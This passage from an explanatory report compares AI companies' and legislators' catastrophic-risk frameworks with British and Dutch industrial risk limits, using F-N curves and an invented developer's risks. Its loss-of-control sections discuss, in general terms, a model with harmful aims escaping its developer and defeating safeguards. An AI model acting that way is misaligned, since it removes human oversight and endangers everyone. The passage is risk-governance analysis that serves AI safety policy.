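Anthropic does not attach a figure to "low", as HSE does to "broadly acceptable". If "low" meant anything up to 1 in 1,000 a year, four threats rated "low" could add up to nearly 4 in 1,000, and readers could not tell from Anthropic's scale whether that total was still "low".

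METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) that models automating research posed a very low risk of catastrophe. METR (2026) had access to some unpublished material and concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. It found significant problems with the argument's rigour and with how Anthropic interpreted evidence about the use of its models. In an updated review, METR wrote that it would probably disagree with "very low" on the report's evidence alone, though it also weighed evidence that had appeared later. METR could dispute the reasoning, but it could not recalculate a probability, as an engineer reviewing a chemical site would, because the report did not state one.

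The August report also revealed a failure in the safeguards behind an earlier rating. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that block requests for help with biological weapons, but they did not run on 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and rud.is reports that Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for the less advanced weapons threat. Anthropic could have used a numerical analysis to show how much of the estimated risk depended on the classifiers and how much it changed when they were off.

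### How the frameworks score on risk tolerance

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). For each score, they gave supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

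Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on each criterion would have got 54% overall.

All 12 companies scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance, the maximum risk they will accept. Their thresholds often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. To score well, a company would have to state a probability and a severity, such as at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its models contribute to an attack that kills 1,000 or more people. It would then have to tie its tests and safeguards to that tolerance and justify the link with risk modelling.

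Stelling and colleagues give two reasons for wanting the tolerance in writing. If a company doesn't write its tolerance down, it still sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards, and outsiders can hardly examine it. A written tolerance also makes it obvious when standards slip. The second reason applies to Anthropic's rewrite of its policy two months later, which dropped a promise to keep the company's risk acceptable whatever its competitors did. The old policy gave no figure for "acceptable", so nobody can calculate how much more risk the new one permits.

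The scoring criteria follow the framework that Campos and colleagues proposed, and Campos and Papadatos helped write both papers, so a low score partly means that a company has not adopted SaferAI's own approach. The researchers also scored only whether a commitment was present, not its quality or whether the company kept it. A company that published a very lax tolerance might therefore outscore a more careful company that published none. The low scores on tolerance are still convincing, because readers can check whether a policy contains a number.

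Most companies also scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks, which separate thresholds cannot cover.

Developers' main defence is that they can measure capabilities but not yet risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, prefers capability thresholds for this reason. A company can test what a model can do before releasing it, but the chance of a disaster also depends on attackers, defences and events for which there is little or no historical data. The scores are consistent with this, since even a company with the best practices found anywhere would have scored only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, compared with 75% on governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from other industries, but that methods for analysing AI risk may still need to be developed.

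This is a good reason not to base each release decision on a doubtful estimate, but a weaker reason not to state a risk tolerance, since Koessler and colleagues would use one mainly to set the capability thresholds.

### Comparing a model with its competitors

Some capability thresholds measure what a model adds to a fixed baseline, so a competitor's new release cannot make the test easier to pass. To judge whether a model gives novices meaningful help with weapons, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic asks whether a model could replace specialists whom a team would need if the best AI models were still those of 2023.

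However, decisions about releasing a model may depend on competitors. OpenAI once said it would not release any model with more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025, it said it would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI added that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

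Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards together. Suppose two companies each block 99 of every 100 attempts to get help with a weapon. One then weakens its safeguards and blocks only 95. Attackers switch to its model, and five attempts in 100 succeed instead of one. The other company can now weaken its own safeguards to the same level and add almost no marginal risk. If the first company then drops to 90, the second can follow, again adding almost no marginal risk, and ten attempts in 100 succeed, up from one at the start.

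Anthropic replies that a single company cannot control the total. It says that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. The example partly supports this, because attackers would use the weaker model whatever the second company did. But the first company could make the same argument about a third, and every company would then have a reason to lower its standards but not to raise them.

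The reply also works better for misuse than for misaligned AI. A criminal who can already get help from one model gains little from another. But one company's risk from misaligned AI does not reduce another's, so if two companies each run a 1 in 1,000 chance a year that their own systems cause a disaster, the combined chance is about 2 in 1,000. HSE's limits likewise do not allow the owner of a chemical site to impose more risk just because the plant next door is dangerous.

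Anthropic has adopted some rules to account for total risk. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. If the industry's total risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. When the argument from marginal risk plays a major role, the board and an independent trust must also approve the Risk Report.

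These rules would stop the total from growing entirely unnoticed, but they do not limit it. Anthropic commits to delaying its most capable models if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a similar model, or if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. In a close race with a careless competitor, it says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

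### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice. The code covers the same four hazards as OpenAI's framework: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each hazard, a developer must define measurable tiers of risk based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. Adding estimates of risk is optional. The developer must then apply a safety margin and decide whether the risk is acceptable.

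The code also requires the developer to decide whether the "overall systemic risk" is acceptable, which means considering the hazards together. Most company policies do not require this. But the code gives no method for adding the risks and sets no maximum for the total. A developer could meet the requirement with a written judgement, much as Dutch authorities justify a group risk in writing. However, the Dutch authorities have an orientation value to compare the group risk with, and they do not own the site.

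Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore reject a developer's reasoning about acceptable risk, but it has no numerical limit to test that reasoning against.

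### Death counts in American law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the law lists, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or a model escaping its developer's control. OpenAI's framework is narrower on this point because it refers only to deaths.

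New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, set its threshold for harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. Later amendments rewrote much of the act to follow California's law.

HSE's 2001 limit for chemical sites also starts from 50 deaths, which makes the difference easy to see.

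| Rule | Harm | Allowed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, 2001 | 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| California | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident | None given; the risk is "foreseeable and material" |
| New York, as first passed | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries | None given; the risk must not be "unreasonable" |

The American laws specify N but describe F only in words, so a regulator can't plot them as a point on an F-N graph. California's definition determines which risks a developer must write about but, unlike HSE's limit, doesn't restrict how much of that risk it may create.

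The definition also omits some of the harm that an F-N curve would show. If criminals used a model in 100 separate attacks on hospitals and killed ten people each time, 1,000 people would die, but no single incident would pass the threshold of 50. An attack that killed 40 people and caused $900 million in damage would fall below both of California's thresholds, because the law counts deaths and damage separately.

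The way California enforces the law may even discourage companies from adopting numerical limits. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company faces fines of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation. The state can check a promise to keep the chance of a disaster below 1 in 10,000 a year against the company's own estimates, but it would find it much harder to show that a company had broken a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

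## Whether the frequencies can be estimated

Applying industrial risk limits requires estimates of how often accidents happen, and AI developers doubt that anyone can yet make such estimates for their models. Engineers have made them for chemical plants for half a century, but when several teams study the same plant, their estimates of how often the same accident will happen can differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

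### How an analyst estimates the risk from a plant

The analyst first lists the ways a dangerous substance could escape, such as a burst tank or a broken pipe. For some of these, records from many sites show how often similar equipment has failed. For others, the analyst draws a fault tree, which works backwards from the accident to the failures that could combine to cause it. The analyst then multiplies the figures for these failures, as HSE did for a reactor's pumps and shutdown system.

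An event tree traces the possible outcomes of a release. Computer models calculate how fast the substance escapes and how far away a cloud, fire or blast could do harm in different weather. A map of the population shows how many people are within that distance by day and by night.

The example below follows a petrol tank that loses all its contents in ten minutes. *Benchmark study for a flammable liquid depot* (Lenoble, Kooi and Antoine, 2011) gives the standard Dutch figures for the first two steps, which are a release frequency of 5 in a million per year and a 6.5% chance that the petrol ignites at once. The other figures are invented. If the petrol does not ignite at once, the wind carries the vapour towards a shop one time in five, and the shop is open 40% of the time.

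| Outcome | Calculation | Frequency, in a million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol ignites at once | 5 × 0.065 | 0.325 |
| Vapour drifts away from the shop | 5 × 0.935 × 0.8 | 3.740 |
| Vapour reaches the shop when it is closed | 5 × 0.935 × 0.2 × 0.6 | 0.561 |
| Vapour reaches the shop when it is open | 5 × 0.935 × 0.2 × 0.4 | 0.374 |
| All outcomes | | 5.000 |

If the vapour always ignites at the shop and kills 30 people when the shop is open, the tank adds a 30-death accident with a frequency of 0.374 in a million a year. This is about a third of the frequency allowed for a whole site at 30 deaths under the Dutch orientation value. The analyst repeats the calculation for every possible release and type of weather, then adds up the frequencies.

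The weak point is the starting figure of 5 in a million. The analysts who chose it first estimated that a pressurised tank has a major release with a frequency of 1 in a million a year. They split this equally between a sudden release and a ten-minute one, then judged that unpressurised tanks were ten times as likely to fail, which gave 5 in a million for each. For a small leak, they multiplied the combined frequency of the two major releases by ten. Many other Dutch failure frequencies come from studies of the early 1980s, and attempts to update them have had little success.

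### One fuel depot, two methods

Lenoble and his co-authors worked for RIVM and INERIS, the French national institute for industrial risks. Each institute applied its own country's approach to the same fictitious depot, which had seven tanks, a pipeline and a truck loading area.

RIVM and INERIS included different accidents. RIVM included the ten-minute release, which turned out to cause most of the risk outside the site, but INERIS did not. INERIS included explosions inside tanks and "boil-over", in which water at the bottom of a burning crude oil tank boils and throws out a fireball. RIVM left out tank explosions because it expected them to do little harm beyond the site, and boil-over because people would have time to leave. INERIS calculated that boil-over could kill people 630 metres away, but only after more than 52 hours.

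INERIS and RIVM also disagreed about frequencies. For a spill into the basin around a tank, INERIS used between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 a year, while RIVM used 1 in 10,000 for a small spill and 1 in 100,000 for a large one. Lenoble and colleagues thought there were too few data to tell which figures were best.

Even so, the areas where the two countries would ban new buildings matched in most places around the depot. This was partly because both institutes treated fires close to the tanks in a similar way, and partly because their differences cancelled out. For example, INERIS assumed frequent spills but gave petrol only a 1 in 100 chance of igniting in the basin, so it put the frequency of a fire there at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year. RIVM assumed that large spills of petrol were much rarer but that nearly all of them could ignite, so its figure for a fire could be as high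 as 1 in 100,000 a year, the bottom of INERIS's range. The matching maps are reassuring for a planner, but they're weak evidence that either method is accurate, because errors might not cancel out at another site.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

A larger test, the European ASSURANCE project, ran from 1998 to 2001. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams from different countries analysed the same ammonia store. It had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and places to unload ships and trucks. The teams visited the site, received the same documents and could question the staff. Six teams estimated probabilities, while the seventh counted how many independent safeguards would have to fail for each accident to happen.

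All the teams studied 11 specified accidents. The organisers then found that some disagreements came from misunderstandings about the plant. For one pipe, the teams had assumed lengths from 10 to 1,000 metres. The teams agreed on common facts and recalculated the frequencies. The table shows the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest.

| Accident | First estimates | After agreeing on the facts |
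|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Rupture of a pressurised tank | 26 | 33 |
| Break at the ship unloading arm | 1,400 | 615 |
| Break at the truck unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Common facts greatly improved agreement about pipes but not about everything else. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as a factor of 10 to 100 for everything except the truck unloading arm, but their figures show wider gaps for several accidents. The spread for the truck's tank grew because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold.

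One team's estimate accounted for most of the spread for the truck unloading arm. The team considered four causes: the arm breaking, the truck moving, a defective flange, and badly connected flanges. It found general failure data only for the first and had to guess the other three, and these guesses made up most of its total. Without this team, the highest estimate would be 40 times the lowest. The team may have been too pessimistic, or the others may have underestimated real dangers. Nobody knew the plant's true frequencies, so the project could measure how closely the teams agreed but could not determine which was right.

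The teams' estimates of the consequences also differed. If a pressurised tank burst in a light wind, the distance at which the gas could kill 1% of people ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. For a ship's tank spilling onto water, it ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. Experts did not know how much of the ammonia would evaporate, and the teams' figures ranged from 8% to 60%. The term "catastrophic rupture" was also ambiguous. For the refrigerated tank, some teams took it to mean that the whole contents escaped at once, while others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid.

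These differences also affected the measures that regulators use. The average radius of the contour for an individual risk of 1 in a million a year ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres, so one planner might restrict building on four times as much land as another. For societal risk, which was calculated for an invented population denser than the real one around the plant, the number of deaths at a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year ranged from 20 to 2,000.

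Such a spread matters when the limit falls inside it. At 1 in 100,000 a year, the Dutch orientation value allows accidents with up to ten deaths, and every team would find that the plant exceeds it. HSE's 2001 line allows up to 1,000 deaths, which is inside the teams' range, so whether the plant passed at that frequency would depend on which team assessed it.

The six teams that estimated probabilities agreed much better on how the accidents ranked by likelihood. Nearly all put the same few accidents among the most likely, and all six rated the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely. The team that counted safeguards reached quite different conclusions, partly because its method ignored how reliable each safeguard was.

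Teams may also be overconfident. Lauridsen and colleagues recall an earlier exercise in which each team gave an error range for its own result. These ranges were much narrower than the differences between teams.

### Why regulators still use the estimates

One way to reduce disagreement between analysts is to prescribe the method. In a study for the Dutch government published in 2001, five consultancies calculated the risk of the same imaginary site, and their results differed by at least a factor of ten. This led the government to prescribe the software and the failure frequencies, but any error in the prescribed figures now affects every site.

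Estimates are also more reliable for comparing options than for testing a limit. If every frequency at the invented chemical site were really ten times higher, the fire would still be the main danger to the nearest neighbours, and preventing it would still help them most. But the site would exceed both HSE's 2001 line and HSE's maximum individual risk for the public. Dutch authorities use estimates this way when they compare a proposed development with the current situation and at least one safer alternative.

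However, the fixed Dutch method gives no credit for extra safety measures, which can distort such comparisons. Lenoble and colleagues describe a database of 54 storage-tank incidents that killed people outside the site or could have done so. Analysts matched 17 of these to the ten-minute release, and seven of those began with an overfilled tank. An extra automatic cut-off that worked nine times in ten would therefore reduce the frequency of this release by about 37%.

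Analysts also add margins by making cautious assumptions. For individual risk, the Dutch method assumes that any flammable cloud that crosses the site boundary will ignite when it is at its largest. INERIS assumed that every spill that ignites causes a fire in the pool, a fire in the cloud and an explosion. Such margins protect against moderate errors, but a tenfold margin gives little protection when estimates differ by a factor of 14,000.

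Finally, regulators can correct mistakes. In France and the Netherlands, owners of the most hazardous sites must update their safety reports every five years. Tanks and pipes change slowly enough for this to work.

### A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

The most detailed comparable work on AI concerns cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated the effect of AI on nine kinds of attack. Many of them work at SaferAI, whose researchers also scored the companies' safety frameworks. For each kind of attack, they calculated:

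expected damage a year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They broke each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics. An attacker might have to get into a network, run malicious software and then lock the victim's files. Threat intelligence, past cases and expert review supplied figures for attackers who make little or no use of AI.

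The researchers then estimated what AI adds. They used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators of a model's ability. For one kind of attack, nine cybersecurity experts judged how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty. They did this in two rounds, with a discussion in between. The researchers also used language models to simulate experts and produce estimates for all nine kinds of attack, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. A computer then drew random values from the estimated ranges many times and combined them into a distribution of total damage.

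Small changes matter because their effects multiply, as an invented example shows. Suppose 50 groups each make four attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $2 million in damage. Expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises these figures to 60 groups, six attempts, 7% and $2.5 million, expected damage rises to $63 million a year, although no single factor has grown by more than half.

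Murray and colleagues found that the AI systems available at the time increased the expected damage in seven of the nine cases. The expected damage would be significantly higher still if a model could reliably solve every task in the two sets. All four factors contributed, and AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse.

The experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage they cause, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. Disagreement also grew as the tasks became harder, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable models. The simulated experts gave similar probabilities to the human ones but often predicted smaller increases in the quantities, and therefore a lower total risk. They were also more certain, but this isn't a sign of accuracy, since the engineering teams gave error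 ranges that were too narrow.

If an analyst knows each of the four factors only to within a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the comparable range for the product is a factor of nine in either direction. If one mistaken belief about AI shifts all four estimates in the same direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of 81.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They published the numbers so that experts can pinpoint their disagreements, as the ASSURANCE teams did when they found that they had assumed different lengths of pipe. The results are also in money rather than deaths, so comparing them with HSE's line would require estimating how many people each attack might kill and how often.

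### Biological weapons and loss of control

Work on other AI risks is less complete. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, identifies only a few publications as the foundation of the field. It covers SaferAI's method and a framework that sets risk thresholds using a Bayesian network, a diagram of events whose probabilities depend on one another. In 2025, Wisakanto and colleagues proposed systematic methods for identifying and analysing AI risks. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, they adapted these methods from nuclear power and aviation.

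Touzet and colleagues found that published scenarios, including those for biological threats, usually covered only part of the chain from a dangerous ability to actual harm. Most published estimates covered abilities alone. If an experiment showed that a model doubled a novice's chance of completing a laboratory procedure, an analyst would still need estimates for every other stage of an attack, for how many people would try, and for how many people would die.

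The frequency of loss of control is even harder to estimate, because an analyst would need the probability that a model has harmful aims, acts on them outside the laboratory and defeats the safeguards. Touzet and colleagues warn that a model's behaviour in tests provides little certainty about what it will do in other environments. Anthropic's formula for misaligned AI has similar terms, but the company describes them in words instead of giving numbers.

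### Past incidents and deliberate attackers

Major accidents at chemical plants are also rare, as the database of only 54 tank incidents shows. Plant analysts therefore break an accident down into failures of common parts, such as pumps and valves. Cybersecurity analysts can do something similar, because criminals already attack companies often and there are records of their methods. But they lack a long record of attacks with the latest AI models, so they have to judge how a test score translates into success against a real company. Touzet and colleagues list validating that link as work still to be done. There is far less experience with any stage of a biological attack that kills thousands of people.

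Deliberate attackers also make frequencies hard to estimate. Industry faces this problem too, and HSE named deliberate interference as something that nuclear analysts might have missed. But a plant analyst can estimate how often leaks occur without studying saboteurs, whereas misuse of AI always involves somebody who wants to cause harm.

Attackers look for ways around safeguards, unlike corroding pipes. Suppose an AI company's safeguards fail in one of every 1,000 attempts to get dangerous help. If 1,000 people each try once, there is about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. That person may then publish the method, and the safeguards will fail for everyone who uses it. Success can also attract more attackers, so the number of attempts and the chance of success are not independent. Touzet and colleagues report that published AI risk estimates often neglect such links.

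### Systems that change between assessments

A failure rate from the early 1980s can still be useful for a steel tank, but an estimate for an AI model may be out of date within months, because developers release new models, users connect them to new tools, and attackers learn how to use them. Plants change too, though their owners usually know about the changes, such as a replaced pump or a doubled quantity of ammonia.

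Murray and colleagues designed their method so that, once experts have linked test scores to risk, an analyst can enter a new model's score without repeating the whole study. This works only while the tests can distinguish between models. If two models solve every task, they get the same estimate, even if one is much more capable. The analyst then needs harder tests and new judgements from experts, who disagreed most about the hardest tasks. Changes in society's defences can also make the estimated damage for a given score too high or too low.

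### Causes that hazards share

A total limit requires analysts to add up hazards that may have a common cause, like the earthquake that could set off all three accidents at the invented chemical site. Plant analysts know this problem well. At the fictitious depot, INERIS treated any fire or explosion that could damage other equipment as a possible cause of another accident. It calculated that an explosion in one jet fuel tank could damage equipment up to 45 metres away. The crude oil tank was 46 metres away, so INERIS did not count the explosion as a danger to it, though a slightly different blast model would have put it within range.

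Operators can at least place tanks far apart, but the biological and cyber hazards of an AI system come from the same model. One event, such as theft of the model, could remove the safeguards against both. Suppose each set of safeguards fails in one year out of 100. If the failures are independent, both sets fail in the same year about once in 10,000 years. If theft is the only cause and always defeats both, they fail together once in 100 years. Expected deaths from the two hazards may be the same in both cases, but years with both kinds of attack would be much more likely in the second.

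Adding up scenarios can also overstate the total. If the same criminal group appears in three of the nine kinds of cyberattack but has enough people for only one, the sum counts its attacks three times. To calculate the total, an analyst therefore needs to know which hazards share attackers as well as which share safeguards.

### Hazards nobody has listed

A risk analysis cannot include an accident that nobody thought of. The ammonia teams chose scenarios that differed in detail, but they all identified the most important events, which is somewhat reassuring. The fuel depot analyses are less reassuring. RIVM uses its ten-minute release partly to represent explosions like the one at Buncefield in 2005, where a tank overflowed and a large cloud of vapour exploded. INERIS calculated a much smaller cloud for an overfilled tank and had no equivalent scenario.

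A plant's contents limit what can happen in an accident. An ammonia store can release no more ammonia than it holds, and chemists know what ammonia does to people. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable inventory, because its uses depend on the instructions and tools that people give it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

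The sum is therefore only a minimum, even if every estimate on the list is accurate. Suppose a developer may have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of contributing to an event with 1,000 or more deaths. It finds four types of hazard, each with a chance of 2 in 100,000, and passes with a total of 8 in 100,000. If it has missed a fifth with a chance of 3 in 100,000, it is actually over the limit. The developer could reserve part of its allowance for missed hazards, but the size of that reserve would be a matter of judgement, like HSE's factor of ten for human error at nuclear stations.

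## The industrial limits applied to an invented AI developer

This section applies each industrial rule to the same invented AI developer, whose models can cause deaths in three ways. Criminals can use them to attack computers that hospitals depend on, somebody can use them to make a biological weapon, or a model can escape human control. The frequencies and numbers of deaths in the table below are also invented and are not estimates for any real company.

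| Hazard type | Invented frequency a year | Invented deaths | Expected deaths a year | F at that number of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 1.011 in 1,000 |
| Biological attack | 1 in 100,000 | 1 million | 10 | 1.1 in 100,000 |
| Loss of control | 1 in a million | 8 billion (everyone) | 8,000 | 1 in a million |

F(100) is the sum of all three frequencies, and the F-N curve has three steps, like the curve for the invented chemical site. That site's three hazards contributed equally to its expected deaths, but loss of control contributes more than 99.8% of the developer's 8,010 expected deaths. The developer's total therefore depends almost entirely on the frequency of loss of control, which is the hardest of the three to estimate.

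### A risk that everyone runs

If the victims of the two attacks could be anyone in the world, each person's yearly risk of death is 1 in a million from loss of control, about 1 in 800 million from a biological attack and 1 in 80 billion from a cyberattack. The total, 1.001 in a million, is almost exactly the level below which HSE calls a risk broadly acceptable, and a hundredth of its maximum for the public.

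HSE looks at the most exposed person rather than the average one, but this makes little difference. If the biological attack always struck the same city of 10 million people and killed a tenth of them, each resident's risk would rise to 2 in a million, which is still near the bottom of the tolerable zone.

An individual risk limit keeps total expected deaths low only when few people are exposed. A risk of 1 in a million a year means 0.002 expected deaths a year among the 2,000 neighbours of the chemical site, but 8,000 a year among 8 billion people.

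In 2001, HSE classed limits of this kind as "equity-based", meaning they give every individual a right to a certain level of protection. Such a limit prevents a factory from exposing its neighbours to an unfair share of danger. Loss of control would endanger everyone equally, so a test for unfair shares gives little reason to reject that risk.

HSE wrote in 1992 that individual risk was not an adequate measure of the total risk, because the number of people at risk also matters. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a "societal" goal for reactors, but NRC (1998) acknowledged that its staff tested this goal by averaging the risk to individuals, while its other analyses added up the risk to everyone. For the developer, averaging gives a risk of 1 in a million, and adding gives 8,010 deaths a year.

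A 1 in a million risk to each person in a population is not always alarming. HSE compared this level with the risk of being electrocuted at home, which nearly everyone in Britain faced and which killed about 40 people a year. Those deaths happened one at a time, and HSE later argued that electricity saves many more lives than it takes. Societal risk limits exist because some hazards, such as loss of control of an AI, would cause no deaths in almost every year but would kill many people at once, or in this case everyone, if they occurred.

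### The developer's curve and the limit lines

The next table compares the developer's curve with HSE's 2001 line for chemical sites, F(N) = 0.01/N, and with the Dutch formula, F(N) = 0.001/N².

| Deaths (N or more) | The developer | British line | Excess | Dutch formula | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.011 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 times | 1 in 10 million | 10,000 times |
| 1 million | 1.1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1,100 times | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 11 billion times |
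| 8 billion | 1 in a million | 1.25 in a trillion | 800,000 times | 1.6 in 10²³ | 6 × 10¹⁶ times |

HSE published both British criteria in the same document, but they give opposite results. The developer's risk is so low under the individual criterion that a regulator would hardly ask for improvements, yet it is up to 800,000 times too high under the societal criterion.

Suppose an activity has only one possible accident, which would kill everyone exposed to it. Each person's individual risk then equals the frequency of the accident, which the line limits to 0.01 divided by the number of people. For 100 people, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, the same as HSE's maximum individual risk. For 10,000 people, it is 1 in a million. For any larger group, the line forbids some risks that are broadly acceptable under the individual criterion. Few chemical accidents could kill more than 10,000 people,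 so this conflict between the two criteria rarely arises in industry.

The excess at 100 deaths is the most meaningful of the three, because HSE drew the line for accidents of about that size. The developer also fails a test that doesn't depend on the line's shape at high death tolls. HSE's guidance for inspectors, since withdrawn, put the upper boundary for a chemical site at 0.075 expected deaths a year, and the cyberattack alone accounts for 0.1.

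### What the rules would permit for extinction

Each industrial rule can be turned into a maximum yearly chance of human extinction, if we assume that extinction is the only hazard.

| Rule | Largest permitted chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| British maximum individual risk | 1 in 10,000 a year | 800,000 a year |
| British broadly acceptable level | 1 in a million a year | 8,000 a year |
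| British line for chemical sites | 1.25 in a trillion a year | 0.01 a year |
| American collective limit for rockets | 1.25 in 100 trillion per launch | 0.0001 per launch |
| Dutch formula | 1.6 in 10²³ a year | 1 in 8 trillion a year |

The highest yearly figure is about 6 billion billion times the lowest. The American limit would apply to AI only if releasing a model counted as a launch.

These figures don't establish how much risk of extinction is acceptable, because nobody chose either country's slope with extinction in mind. HSE based its line on an accident with 50 deaths, and 8 billion is 160 million times as many. The Dutch decree stops at 1,000 deaths. When the lines are extended this far, small changes in slope have large effects. If HSE had chosen a slope of -1.1 instead of -1, its limit would be about 20% lower at 500 deaths and about 85% lower at 8 billion.

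The lines also cover only people alive now. Extinction would leave no survivors to rebuild and no future generations, and these losses might justify a much steeper slope.

Physicists who worked on the atomic bomb faced the same question. One of them, Arthur Compton, reportedly said he would have stopped the first test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million. The invented developer would reach that level of risk in three years. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) reports that Hans Bethe, another of the physicists, thought Compton had made the number up.

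Kent was mainly concerned with a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Some people feared that its collisions could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. A group of physicists used astronomical observations to show that the chance was less than 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten years, and called this safe. Kent multiplied this upper bound by the world's 6 billion people and got 120 expected deaths. He doubted that anyone would have authorised an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The true risk may have been zero, but Kent argued that if a bound is the only reassurance, people should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were that high.

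Kent then derived a limit from British policy on radioactive waste, which aimed to keep the risk to the most exposed people below 1 in a million a year. He treated this as a limit on the chance of an accident that kills about five people. Killing everyone would be about a billion times worse, so he concluded that the chance of extinction should be well below 1 in 10¹⁵ a year. Counting 10¹⁷ future lives lowered the figure to 1 in 10²².

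Kent's calculation has the same weakness as extending a limit line. The waste policy limits the risk to each person in a small group. It would permit a 1 in a million chance of extinction if applied literally to a group of 8 billion. Kent's answer is a billion times stricter because he read an individual limit as a societal one. That reading is reasonable, but the policy does not establish it.

Some people instead compare new risks with natural ones. Kent cites an estimate that the chance of an asteroid 10 kilometres wide hitting the Earth is 1 in 100 million a year. Loss of control at the invented developer is a hundred times as likely. But the comparison does not explain why a larger unavoidable danger would justify accepting an avoidable one.

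Showing that an activity met the extended British line would also be very hard. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* puts the risk from particle accelerators below 1 in a trillion a year, just inside that line. The argument is that similar collisions happen more often in nature than in experiments and have not destroyed the planet in billions of years. AI has no such natural record, so a developer couldn't demonstrate a risk that low even if it were real. A regulator that adopted the limit would in effect ban the activity. HSE accepted in 2001 that some consequences may be too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood", but anyone who wants a ban on these grounds should argue for it directly.

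One of Kent's arguments does not depend on a limit line. If killing 8 billion people at once is at least as bad as killing 8 billion people separately, the developer's risk of loss of control is at least as bad as the certainty of 8,000 deaths a year. This is a strong reason not to call the risk "broadly acceptable". It doesn't prove that nobody should tolerate the risk, since HSE noted in 1992 that traffic killed more than 5,000 people a year in Britain and people still used the roads. But a developer that imposed such a risk would need a very large benefit to justify it, and consent from more people than its customers.

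### One total or separate limits

A regulator could apply the British line to the developer's total or give each hazard type its own line. Suppose each of the three types gets the full line, and each type's curve lies exactly on it. The developer's total is then 0.03/N, three times the line. If five developers each have that total, their combined total is 0.15/N, or 15 times the line.

| Risk of 100 or more deaths | Permitted frequency a year |
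|---|---|
| One line for everything | 1 in 10,000 |
| One developer, a full line for each of three hazard types | 3 in 10,000 |
| Five such developers | 15 in 10,000 (about once in 670 years) |

The total reaches three times the line only where all three curves meet the line at the same number of deaths. If the invented developer reduced each of its three events exactly to the line, its total at 100 deaths would exceed the line by only 0.01%, because the line allows the biological attack only a ten-thousandth as often as the cyberattack. Real attacks of either kind could kill 100 people, 10,000 or a million, so separate limits on each event would allow much more risk than a single limit on the total.

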